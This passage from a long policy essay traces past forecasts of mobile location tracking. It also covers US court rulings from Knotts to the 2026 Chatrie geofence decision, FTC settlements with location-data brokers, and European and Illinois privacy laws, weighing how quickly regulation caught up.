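| Forecast | That tracking would be possible | Who would do it | By what channel | Whom it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
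| Brin | Partly | Partly | Missed | Partly |
| Clarke | Right | Right | Partly | Right |
| FTC workshop | Right | Right | Partly | Partly |
| Dobson and Fisher | Right | Partly | Missed | Partly |
| Blumberg and Eckersley | Right | Partly | Partly | Right |

Other readers might change a grade or two, but it would be hard to argue that anyone got the channel fully right. The workshop came close on the carriers, since Hendricks had identified the gap through which aggregators later resold locations. It was vaguer about apps, which hardly existed on phones then. A decade later, *Location and Tracking of Mobile Devices* (Michael and Clarke, 2013) listed smartphone apps that report their own location among the main ways of tracking people.

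Clarke was the most accurate about victims. He named people who would be in danger if others could find them, including victims of domestic violence, protected witnesses, VIPs and undercover security staff. The tracking of President Trump through a Secret Service agent's phone later confirmed his prediction about VIPs. Speakers at the workshop spent more time on unwanted advertising. At the time, Americans paid for incoming mobile calls, so a shop that contacted passers-by would have cost them money as well as annoying them.

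Clarke also forecast that governments would probably impose little substantive regulation, because executives in agencies and companies had too much power. In *Responsible application of artificial intelligence to surveillance*, Clarke (2022) concluded that many users of surveillance technology had avoided meaningful regulation, although he was in effect assessing his own forecast.

The five forecasts were not all independent. Clarke cited Brin and wrote his paper partly at the invitation of EPIC's Marc Rotenberg, and another EPIC lawyer spoke at the FTC workshop. The industry speakers deserve more weight because they had less to gain from raising the alarm. One of them, Reuven Carlyle of XY Point, feared that some firms would treat people's location histories as available to anyone with the technology to capture them.

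### Three things that were hard to see

Nobody at the workshop described advertising auctions as a source of location data. The advertisers there expected to use location to deliver a message, such as a discount at a nearby coffee shop. One company, Invertix, already ran a system in Europe and Asia that let phone users choose which merchants could see their location and at what hours. Advertising auctions gave users no such choice. Carlyle's fear comes closest to what Mobilewalla allegedly did with those auctions.

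Government purchases were nearly as hard to foresee. Speakers at the workshop expected the police and civil litigants to go through the courts. In its 2009 press release, EFF warned that stored data would be available for anyone "to buy, steal, or obtain by subpoena". That warning covers purchases by government agencies but does not single them out. Clarke's prediction that open access would replace warrants describes the result well but does not explain how agencies would bring it about.

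In a passage collected by Elon University, one writer foresaw searches that start from a place. The writer imagined proposals to fit every vehicle with a transmitter. After a drive-by shooting, a judge could then authorise a query about which vehicles had been in a two-block area during a particular half-hour. This is very nearly a geofence warrant. The writer would have voted against the transmitters, but people later bought phones that made the same kind of search possible.

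A diligent legislator could therefore have found published predictions of much of how location surveillance would spread, along with many warnings that never came true.

### Alarms that came to nothing

Implanted chips were one of the most persistent predictions. Wired's *A Chip for Every Child?* (1995) described an identification tag the size of a grain of rice that vets were injecting into pets. The seller feared a public relations disaster and forbade its dealers to put the tags in people, but the article ended with the question of whether a chip in the shoulder would be simpler than carrying a collection of cards. Clarke expected chips in prisoners and dementia patients before long. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a chip for sale in 2004, and two years later Herbert, in *No Direction Home*, called for much tighter rules on human implants than on trackers in company cars.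 Implants are still rare in people today, though they are routine in pets.

Dobson went further and told CNN that the world was "only one technological step" from a device that would burn or sting people who strayed a metre off a set path, according to Gizmodo's *Geoslavery*. The Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, warned about satellite tracking of people on parole, which cost about $12.50 a day, compared with $40 for prison. It quoted a prediction that most of the population could end up under some kind of government surveillance.

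A legislator could not have avoided these mistakes by listening only to the best forecasters. Clarke and Dobson each made good and bad predictions in the same work or within a short time. Herbert worried about implants in an article that also correctly explained that phone companies received continuous updates on their customers' locations.

In hindsight, people can also count failed predictions as correct. One could call a phone an implant that people carry voluntarily, or say that the prediction about parolees came true through advertising data. Reason's *Slip Sliding Toward Geoslavery?* revived Dobson and Fisher's term when discussing police requests for location data, although such requests do not control where anyone goes. Australian Privacy Foundation's *Location and Tracking of Individuals through their Mobile Devices* (2011) noted that researchers had "long warned" about tracking.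 That was true, but some of those researchers had also long warned about implants, and that prediction did not come true.

In 2005 a university class debated whether Dobson and Fisher were alarmist and published its conclusions in *A Response to the Dobson and Fisher Article* (Oregon State University). The students took the threat seriously but asked whether location services were a bigger hazard than famine, war or disease. They also cited research which found that people may ignore a frightening warning, or even take more risks, if it does not include a workable response.

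### Why the misses have to be counted

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of forgetting false alarms. Suppose that in 2000 there were 100 new technologies that might invade privacy. Ten later did serious harm, and experts had warned about eight of them. Experts had also warned about 32 of the 90 that did not.

Lawmakers in 2000 heard 40 alarms, of which only eight, or 20%, would prove correct. They did not know which ten technologies would cause harm, so an alarm should have raised their estimate of the risk from a technology only from 10% to 20%. Experts did predict 80% of the ten harms, but this does not show that lawmakers ignored excellent advice.

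The difference affects which rules are worth making. Suppose a rule would prevent $50 million of harm if the alarm were correct and nothing if it were false. At a 20% chance that the alarm is correct, the rule is worth $10 million. At 80%, it appears to be worth $40 million. If the rule costs $3 million, it is worth making at either probability. If it costs $30 million, it looks worthwhile in hindsight, but at the time its cost would have exceeded its expected benefit.

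The result depends heavily on the number of false alarms. If the experts had raised false alarms about only two of the 90 harmless technologies, eight of their ten alarms would have been correct, and the hindsight figure of 80% would have been right. Five famous forecasts and a handful of failures are not enough to show how often privacy alarms around 2000 were correct.

Even at the time, lawmakers had good reasons to take the alarm about phone tracking more seriously than the one about implants. Millions of people already carried phones that connected to towers. The FCC had ordered carriers to locate those phones precisely enough for emergency calls, and by late 2001 it had set the end of 2005 as the final deadline. Carlyle told the workshop that businesses would probably find commercial uses for the data once carriers had to collect it. Implants required millions of people to accept something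 that even the seller thought would repel them. Phone tracking was therefore much more likely to become widespread than a typical alarm was to come true, though nobody can say how much more likely.

### How exact a forecast has to be

A forecast has to be accurate only about the things a rule depends on. Congress wrote its 1999 consent law for carriers, so the law depended on carriers remaining the main source of location data. A law covering anyone who held the records would not have depended on that.

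Some of the industry's own guidelines came close to this. The Wireless Advertising Association's guidelines treated a fixed device identifier as personal data even without a name attached, whereas brokers later called such data anonymous. The guidelines did not settle whether location itself was personal. The Wireless Location Industry Association told its members to use identifiable location data only for the purpose for which they had obtained it, unless the customer agreed to another use. It could expel a member that disobeyed but had no power over other companies.

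Of the likely rules, a consent duty needed the most exact forecast. To ask for meaningful consent, a company has to know who will receive the data and what they will do with it, and forecasters got those points wrong. A duty covering every company would have reached apps, but users could still have tapped "allow" without learning about brokers or auctions. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, anticipated this problem when he told the workshop that customers might not know which companies were receiving their data, and that agreeing once, on signing a phone contract, might not be enough. Another speaker noted that many phones could display only 18 characters at a time.

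A ban on selling location data would have held up better, because legislators would not have needed to guess whether the buyer would be an advertiser, a bounty hunter or an intelligence agency. But they could easily have worded it too narrowly. Losing bidders in an advertising auction receive locations without paying for them, so the ban would have had to cover disclosure as well as sale, with exceptions for emergency calls and services the user had requested. Even then, companies could have kept their own records, as Google did with Location History, and police could have demanded them.

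A duty to delete location data would have worked despite the most forecasting errors. Steve Stutman, whose company ClickaDeal planned to send people coupons based on their location, told the workshop that it would erase users' locations from its logs every hour. If the law had required this of everyone who received location data, brokers could not lawfully have built up years of location history. Police could not have searched last month's records for phones near a robbery, and agencies would have had little to buy. Lawmakers would not have needed to foresee auctions, brokers or geofence warrants. Users who wanted a record of their own movements could have kept one on their phones.

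But a deletion rule would not have stopped live tracking. The sheriff who misused Securus and the bounty hunter who found a reporter's phone needed only a current location. Inspectors would also have had to look for hidden copies, and the FCC did not even check whether carriers had obtained consent. A ban on disclosure would have covered the live searches, so the two rules would have worked best together. To justify them, lawmakers needed to believe only that phones would reveal people's locations and that companies would want to keep the records and pass them on. Speakers at the FTC workshop had told the government both things by December 2000.

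## Whether courts and regulators caught up later

Missing the chance to write rules in 2002 would have mattered less if courts and agencies had dealt with abuses soon after they began. Critics of early regulation rely on penalties, lawsuits and rulings after a harm occurs. Such enforcement can make up for a missing rule only if it comes before the practice spreads, changes the behaviour of people who were not in court, and penalises the wrongdoer. The FCC's fines on the carriers became final about five years after the sales had stopped. The Supreme Court's rulings on police tracking and the FTC's cases against brokers are a broader test of whether enforcement can meet these conditions.

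### From the beeper to the phone

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used its signal to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. Knotts had warned that such a ruling would let the police track any citizen. The Court replied that if "dragnet-type" tracking occurred, "there will be time enough then" to consider whether different constitutional principles might apply.

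That was a reasonable answer in 1983, when officers had to plant each beeper and stay near it. But it meant judges would consider mass tracking only after it had begun.

The next major ruling on tracking people's travels came 29 years later. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers attached a GPS device to a suspected drug dealer's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices thought this was a search, but for different reasons. Five relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device, a rationale that would not help someone tracked through her own phone. An overlapping group of five thought that tracking a car for so long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

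Justice Samuel Alito wrote for four justices in that second group. He reasoned that people had never expected the police to follow a car for weeks, because doing so had cost too much. But he doubted that judges should lead the response to rapid technological change. He wrote that "the best solution to privacy concerns may be legislative", because a legislature can gauge public attitudes and draw detailed lines. Congress had passed no law on police use of GPS tracking, so he applied the Fourth Amendment as it stood. When prosecutors tried Jones again, they used his phone company's records instead of the GPS data.

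In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had obtained Timothy Carpenter's cell-site location records from his carriers without a warrant. One carrier produced 127 days of records. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of them was a search. People carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and carriers keep records on everyone, so police can look back at a person's movements from before they suspected her. The Court called its decision narrow and did not decide whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of records, or for a list of every phone that had used a particular tower.

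### The robbery in Midlothian

*Chatrie* began on 20 May 2019, when an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. According to witnesses and camera footage, he had approached from a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. In June they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's Location History. It covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres (about seven hectares) that included the church.

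The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement.

| Step | What Google gave the police | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle during the hour around the robbery, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Locations inside and outside the circle over two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

The magistrate approved all three steps at the start and left the police to choose which users to pursue. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that the officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. For three of the nine users at the second step, the data showed trips to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital.

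Okello Chatrie was one of the three people Google named. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area right afterwards. He pleaded guilty but appealed over the use of the location data.

The lower courts disagreed on the law. In 2022 the trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but let prosecutors use the evidence. Two years later, a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, decided that there had been no search. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the trial judge's decision in a single sentence in *United States v. Chatrie* (2025). Fourteen of its fifteen judges had split evenly on whether the police had conducted a search.

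Meanwhile, the use of geofence warrants had grown. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

### Why two hours was still a search

The Supreme Court ruled six to three on 29 June 2026 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons.

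The government mainly argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that a single trip can be private, for example to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer, and that a geofence lets the police see who visits such a place. She also denied that the police must obtain some minimum amount of information before the Fourth Amendment applies. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In the Court's leading wiretap case, the police had recorded just 18 minutes.

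A time limit would also be easy to evade. If police needed no warrant for six hours of data, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. More fundamentally, taking only two hours of data does little to restrict police who can choose those hours from a record of all a person's movements. Kagan therefore treated access to the stored history as the main danger.

The government conceded that tracking someone into a home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that the police cannot know beforehand where the data will show someone went, so whether they needed a warrant cannot depend on what they find.

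She distinguished *Knotts* because a beeper was a crude device and because the car had been on public roads, whereas a phone goes indoors. The second reason lets the police argue that they need no warrant for cameras that read number plates on public roads.

### Why sharing the data with Google did not matter

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, which dates from two 1970s cases about bank records and dialled numbers. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court had refused to extend the doctrine to phone carriers' location records because they reveal far more, and because customers do not share them in the usual sense, since a phone generates them whenever it is on.

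The government argued that Location History was different because users had to switch it on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan thought the choice was less free than it sounded. Google prompted users repeatedly and often warned them that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. It did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. Kagan added that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or storing a photo. If people lost constitutional protection each time they opted in, she reasoned, very little on a phone would be private.

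American law is now much more sceptical of consent when the police want location data than when businesses do. A user who taps "allow" may still have agreed to let a company collect and sell her location, but the police can no longer cite that tap to justify demanding the data without a warrant.

Gorsuch would have treated Location History as Chatrie's property. Google's terms called it the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it, so Google was looking after it much as a valet looks after a car. This theory would probably give less protection to people whose movements are in a broker's files, since they typically have no agreement with the broker and may not know the files exist.

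### The case for going slowly

Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He thought *Carpenter* did not apply, because the police had asked for only two hours of data, centred on a public place, from a service Chatrie had chosen to use. He also doubted that the majority could explain the limits of its rule, because police can still get bank records without a warrant, even though those records can show that someone visited a clinic or donated to a church.

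His other objection was that the Court was ruling on an obsolete procedure, because Google had moved Location History onto users' devices in 2025 and said it could no longer answer such warrants. He recalled that the Court had recently warned itself not to "embarrass the future" when judging new technology. Dickinson and Frazier echo that phrase in the title of their argument for patience with AI. He also stressed that legislatures had the main responsibility for regulating new methods of investigation.

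Orin Kerr, now a law professor at Stanford, had made the broader case for judicial caution in a 2004 article, *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*. He argued that a court learns about a technology from the facts of one dispute, often years after police began using it. Lower courts must follow its ruling even if it misunderstood the technology or the technology has since changed. A legislature can consult experts, write a detailed rule before any case reaches an appeal, and amend it later. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government in *Chatrie*.

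*Chatrie* partly supports this argument, because the ruling came a year after Google ended the practice that led to it. But Kerr and Alito compare courts with a legislature that acts. California passed a law in 2015 that generally requires a warrant for phone locations, but Congress passed no such general law between *Jones* and *Chatrie*. When neither judges nor legislators set limits, the police and the companies that hold the data set them, as Google did in Midlothian when it made the officers shorten their list.

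### Winning the principle and keeping the conviction

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit without deciding whether the warrant was valid. The Fourth Circuit must consider whether each step had probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and whether the warrant described each step precisely enough. Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that at least the second and third steps failed. The Fourth Circuit has scheduled a new argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

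Chatrie could win on all of this and still lose his appeal. Courts discourage illegal searches mainly through the exclusionary rule, which keeps prosecutors from using the evidence that a search produced. The good-faith exception lets them use it anyway if the police reasonably believed that the search was lawful. An officer with a warrant usually qualifies. To defeat the exception, a defendant generally has to show one of four things:

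- the officer knowingly or recklessly gave the magistrate false information;
- the magistrate approved the application without really considering it;
- the application contained almost no facts;
- the warrant was so obviously defective that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

Chatrie will struggle to show that the good-faith exception doesn't apply, because in 2019 the Supreme Court had not addressed geofence warrants. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the exception will almost certainly allow prosecutors to use the evidence. After Carpenter won in the Supreme Court, an appeals court upheld his convictions under the same exception, because the police had relied in good faith on the law as it stood.

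A good argument for the exception is that suppressing evidence may free a guilty person and cannot deter an officer who had no way of knowing that the search was illegal. In Chatrie's case, suppression may exclude his confession and nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller. But the exception favours new techniques most, since courts have not yet ruled on them.

In *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Kerr argues that this has slowed the law itself. He notes that the Supreme Court decided no case on the Fourth Amendment and new technology for eight years after *Carpenter*. He blames rulings such as *Davis v. United States* (2011), in which the Court limited suppression of evidence to cases where the police were at fault. Defence lawyers stopped bringing novel arguments that would not help their clients. Judges who did hear such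 arguments could apply the good-faith exception without deciding whether the search was legal. With fewer rulings, lower courts disagreed less often, and the Supreme Court usually waits for such disagreements before taking a case.

A hypothetical example shows how weak the incentive to challenge a new technique is. Suppose a lawyer has a 50% chance of persuading a judge that the technique is unconstitutional, and then a 5% chance of overcoming the good-faith exception. The client has a one-in-40 chance of keeping the evidence out, so the lawyer may reasonably spend the time on something else.

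Kerr's evidence comes partly from his own experience. He wrote a ready-made motion challenging warrantless orders that require internet companies to preserve users' records, but found it nearly impossible to get defence lawyers to file it. A research assistant found that federal appeals courts decided fewer Fourth Amendment questions in 2022 than in 2002 or 1982. That count covers all searches, and other changes, such as more plea bargains, could have contributed to the decline.

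Kerr suspects that the justices took up only the Fourth Amendment question in *Chatrie* to force a ruling on it. Alito called the result an "advisory opinion" because it would not help Chatrie. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit was free to reconsider good faith, and that courts may decide the constitutional question first to guide the police.

The ruling can still change what police do, because many apps continue to store locations. NC Criminal Law gives the example of the Starbucks app, which collects precise locations, and concludes that police would now normally need a valid warrant to get them. Officers who ignore *Chatrie* will find it harder to claim they acted in good faith. The ruling therefore helps future suspects more than the people whose data police obtained over the previous decade.

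### Buying the data instead

*Chatrie* did not decide whether buying location data is a search, and its wording could support either answer. Kagan wrote that the police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the records, but also when they "access" them. Police who buy the records access them without demanding them.

In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that the ruling's reasoning should also cover location data the government buys. If using an app does not count as sharing one's movements with the government, they see no reason why paying a middleman should change that. They expect agencies to find other arguments. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, has argued that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to the location data it buys because the data come with advertising identifiers, not phone numbers. That argument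 is weak because it is easy to identify a phone's owner from where they live and work.

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, whose Fourth Amendment Center litigated *Chatrie*, was more cautious and told its members only that the ruling could help limit access through brokers. Laperruque and Ringrose expect a court challenge to take years. They think Congress could close the loophole faster, although a bill on government purchases has failed there once.

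### Tower dumps

Police can also make a carrier list every phone that connected to a given tower during a given period. This practice, called a "tower dump", does not depend on users installing an app or opting in, and the Court did not rule on it in *Carpenter*. A single sector of the size described in *Carpenter* covers roughly five to 150 times the area of the circle in Midlothian, so a tower dump can sweep in many more bystanders. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers also warns about "area searches", in which carriers use finer measurements to imitate a geofence. Such methods could become more attractive to police now that Google cannot answer geofence warrants.

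Courts had begun to object before *Chatrie*. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that geofence warrants were unconstitutional because they began by searching every user's data without a suspect. In February 2025 a federal magistrate judge in Mississippi applied that reasoning to tower dumps and refused four FBI applications. The good-faith exception was irrelevant because the FBI had not yet obtained the data. A magistrate who refuses a warrant can therefore protect people whom a later ruling would not, but magistrates usually hear only from the government.

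*United States v. Spurlock* shows that a court can find a search unconstitutional afterwards and still admit the evidence. In April 2025 a federal judge in Nevada held that a tower dump was a search and that the warrant for it was unconstitutionally broad, but she let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, California and other western states. Crocker (2026), in *We’re Asking the Ninth Circuit to Hold Reverse Location Warrants Categorically Unconstitutional*, describes it as the first tower dump case to reach a federal appeals court since *Chatrie*. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief on 3 November asking the court to forbid such warrants altogether.

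Lawfare cautioned that *Chatrie* does not guarantee real limits on digital dragnet searches. If courts approve broad warrants, the police will have to do more paperwork but could collect much the same data.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

None of these rulings limits what brokers sell to private buyers. Federal enforcement against that trade has come mainly from the FTC, which has brought cases against five location sellers under its general power to stop unfair and deceptive practices.

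| Company | Main allegation | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochava | Sold data that could reveal visits to clinics, shelters and places of worship | Lawsuit, August 2022 | Judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 and let an amended one proceed in February 2024 |
| X-Mode | Sold raw location data without removing sensitive places | Settlement, January 2024 | Ban on selling or sharing sensitive location data |
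| InMarket | Did not properly tell app users that it would use their locations for advertising | Settlement, January 2024 | Ban on selling or licensing precise location data |
| Gravy Analytics and Venntel | Used and sold location data without verifying consent | Settlement, December 2024 | Ban on selling, disclosing or using sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement |
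| Mobilewalla | Kept data from advertising auctions it had lost | Settlement, December 2024 | Ban on selling sensitive location data and on keeping auction data for other purposes |

The FTC finalized the X-Mode and InMarket orders in spring 2024 and the other two in January 2025. Such orders normally last 20 years.

Kochava, an Idaho company, contested the FTC's lawsuit. It had offered a free data sample covering more than 61 million devices. The judge accepted that selling such data could injure people by invading their privacy, but he found that the FTC's first complaint did not show a serious enough intrusion or a significant risk of further harm. The agency added details about how Kochava's products could link devices to names and home addresses, and the judge let the case continue about 18 months after the FTC sued.

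The Mobilewalla order is the best evidence for relying on general law, because it dealt with advertising auctions, which the forecasters around 2000 had not predicted. But the order came roughly seven years after the conduct it described began.

The settlements bind only the companies that signed them, though other brokers may take the complaints as a warning. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so the four settling companies paid no penalties. They risk fines of more than $50,000 per violation only if they break their orders. Gravy's order also exempts some of the government uses that privacy groups most want to stop.

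A second agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, proposed a general rule in December 2024. It would have treated many data brokers like credit bureaus, which may sell reports on people only for purposes the law allows. It was unclear how much location data the rule would have covered. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, after a change of administration, and said a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time.

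### How long the limits took

The table below compares only federal limits. Each start date is that of the earliest use clearly documented in court cases, agency records or press reports, so the true lags are probably longer. The choice of warning is partly a matter of judgement. The first row uses Knotts's argument in 1983, and the others use the first fairly specific warning among the filings and forecasts from 2000 to 2009.

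Limits on the police came seven to ten years after the first documented use, while purchases and most broker sales still have none. One likely reason is that prosecutors normally have to reveal a search when they use its results in court, so defendants know about it and have a motive to object. People whose movements a broker has sold usually don't know about the sale and have no similar motive to object.

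| Practice | In use by | Warning | First binding federal limit | Years from use to limit | Years from warning to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police tracking a car by GPS for weeks | 2005 | 1983 | 2012, *Jones* | 7 | 29 |
| Police demanding a week or more of carrier records | 2011 | 2001 | 2018, *Carpenter* | 7 | 17 |
| Police searching a company's location records by area | 2016 | 2009 | 2026, *Chatrie*, with the terms of a valid warrant undecided | 10 | 17 |
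| Carriers selling access to customers' locations | 2016 | 2000 | Consent law in 1999, first final fines in 2024 | 8, to the fines | 24, to the fines |
| Brokers selling app users' locations within the United States | 2018 | 2000 | None for the industry; first FTC orders in 2024 | 8 so far | 26 so far |
| Federal agencies buying location data | 2020 | 2009 | None | 6 so far | 17 so far |

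## Whether early rules worked where they were adopted

Because the United States delayed limits on the location trade, its experience doesn't show what early limits would have achieved. Europe adopted a binding rule on phone locations in 2002, and Illinois regulated face scans in 2008, when few companies used them. More recently, several US states have banned the sale of precise locations, and Google and Apple have made some tracking harder by redesigning their software.

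### Europe's rule for carriers

The European Union adopted its rule on 12 July 2002, twelve days before the FCC declined to write one. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/58/EC* (2002), the ePrivacy Directive, required member states to restrict what carriers did with location data. Under Article 9, a carrier that wanted to use locations for more than connecting and billing calls had to make them anonymous or get the customer's consent. Before asking, it had to explain what data it would use, why, for how long, and whether it would share the data with anyone else. Customers could withdraw their consent at any time, or suspend it for a single connection free of charge.

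Article 9 also limited what companies could do after the customer agreed. Only the carrier and the company providing the service could handle the data, and only as far as the service required. As written, this would have ruled out LocateUrCell's searches for bail companies. Article 6 required carriers to erase or anonymise call records once they no longer needed them, so Europe had something close to a deletion duty from the start.

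European governments soon undermined that duty. In 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London, the EU ordered carriers to keep call records, including the cell where each call began, for six months to two years so police could use them. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the order in 2014.

The directive's other weakness was its narrow scope. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of Europe's data protection regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 13/2011 on Geolocation services on smart mobile devices* (2011) that the location rules bound telecom operators but not apps and online services. Even operators did not always follow the rules properly. According to the European Commission's *Studie der EU Kommission zur ePrivacy Richtlinie* (2015), some mentioned the use of customers' data only in their general terms and conditions, and some of those terms let them use the data for two years after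 a contract ended. The study recommended extending the location rules to every service on public networks.

Europe's early rule therefore had the same gap as the American statute of 1999. But Europe also had a general data protection law from 1995, which applied to almost anyone who handled personal data. The Article 29 Working Party held that this law covered apps. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that law in May 2018. Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and a company that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible purpose. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

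### The Databroker Files

In 2024, reporters from the German news site netzpolitik.org and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk showed how easily a buyer could get Europeans' locations despite these rules. A broker in Florida gave them 3.6 billion location points from Germany as a free sample. A subscription to fresh data from around the world would have cost about $14,000 a month. With partners in other countries, the reporters later collected more samples, which they called the Databroker Files.

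| Published | What the sample covered | Location records | Advertising identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Germany, about two months in late 2023 | 3.6 billion | About 11 million |
| January 2025 | 137 countries, one day in summer 2024 | 380 million | 47 million |
| November 2025 | Belgium, a few weeks in 2024 and 2025 | 278 million | 2.6 million |

There are probably fewer people than identifiers, because brokers sometimes add fake ones to make their files look bigger. But many of the records were real. Dachwitz, Meineck, Henning and colleagues (2025) report in *Targeting the EU* that the Belgian data included 264 devices at the European Commission's headquarters, 756 at the European Parliament and 543 at NATO's headquarters. They used the data to identify the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. Two of the people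 they contacted confirmed that the data showed their homes, workplaces and movements.

netzpolitik.org's *New data set reveals 40,000 apps behind location tracking* (2025) linked the global sample to about 40,000 apps and traced the data to advertising auctions. None of the app companies the reporters contacted said it did business with the broker.

### Why the GDPR did not stop the trade

The GDPR applies to both apps and brokers, so its scope was not the main problem, though it has some gaps. The reporters found their brokers through Datarade, a marketplace in Berlin. The city's data protection commissioner thought the GDPR probably did not apply to Datarade because it only introduces buyers to sellers. European regulators also struggle to enforce their decisions against a broker in Florida.

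The GDPR's reliance on consent was a bigger weakness. The companies say that users agreed, but Germany's federal data protection commissioner considers the trade in location data incompatible with the law. Someone who accepts a weather app's privacy policy cannot make an informed decision about hundreds of companies they have never heard of. According to Dachwitz and colleagues, companies compete to collect as much consent as possible, often by designing misleading screens. The law's designers had expected them to compete for users' trust.

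If the trade is already illegal, however, weak enforcement must be much of the reason it survives. European regulators act mostly on complaints, and people complain about companies they know. They object to faulty cookie banners but rarely to brokers, because they never see their data being sold. Few Americans sue for the same reason. Regulators also lack technical staff. According to netzpolitik.org's *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* (2025), the responsible authority confirmed after the reporters published their findings that WetterOnline, Germany's most popular weather app, had shared precise locations without valid consent.

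Enforcement can work when someone outside the regulator does the investigating. In 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council, a publicly funded watchdog, complained that the dating app Grindr was passing users' locations and other data to advertisers. The following year, Norway's regulator fined Grindr 65 million kroner, then about €6.5 million. By contrast, the four location sellers that settled with the FTC paid no penalties.

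Relying on consent makes enforcement harder, because a regulator has to examine how each app asked its users. Bettina Gayk, the data protection commissioner for North Rhine-Westphalia, told the reporters that she could act only in individual cases. She wanted a law that would fundamentally prohibit passing on locations that could identify someone.

The EU tried to fix the consent problem and failed. The Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation in 2017, and the Parliament wanted it to let people refuse tracking once, in their browser or phone settings, and to make that refusal binding. Advertising companies, Silicon Valley firms and European publishers fought it together. Member states could not agree for years, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. By then the app market was large and well organised, which both supporters of early rules and people who blame lobbying would have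 expected.

At least two of Germany's state criminal police offices have also bought advertising-based location data from brokers, according to heise online's *Advertising tracking*, which found no clear legal basis for using it.

Europe's rules may still have reduced the trade, but nobody has measured how large it would have been without them. The samples came from apps, not carriers, so Article 9 may have restrained the companies it covered. But the reporters had asked for advertising data, which would not have revealed sales by carriers.

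### What the GDPR cost

Economists have measured the GDPR's side effects more carefully than its benefits. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and the number of new apps entering the store fell by half.

Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The economists were more concerned about the fall in new apps, because developers cannot predict which ones will succeed. They estimated that app use, and its benefit to consumers, would be about a third lower in the long run. Dickinson warns about this kind of unseen loss. However, the estimate excludes any gain in privacy, and the GDPR's effect is hard to separate from other changes in a store that serves the whole world.

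A second study supports the complaint that privacy rules favour large firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They mostly dropped small ones, so the market became more concentrated. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers they used had returned to its earlier level.

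Europe took on much of the burden of a strict rule without ending the trade in location data. A broad consent rule burdens every app that handles personal data, including those that sell none. A ban on selling precise locations would affect fewer companies, though nobody has yet measured the burden it would impose.

### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois legislators regulated biometric technology early and let the people affected enforce the law. They passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008 with little opposition. Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had recently gone bankrupt, and legislators worried about what would happen to its customers' prints. But they wrote the law to cover face scans, eye scans and voiceprints too.

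The Act sets several duties for private companies:

- Publish a schedule for deleting the data, at the latest three years after a person's last dealings with the company.
- Tell people in writing what the company is collecting, why and for how long.
- Get a signed release before collecting anything.
- Never sell the data, even with consent.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Government agencies, their contractors and many banks are exempt.

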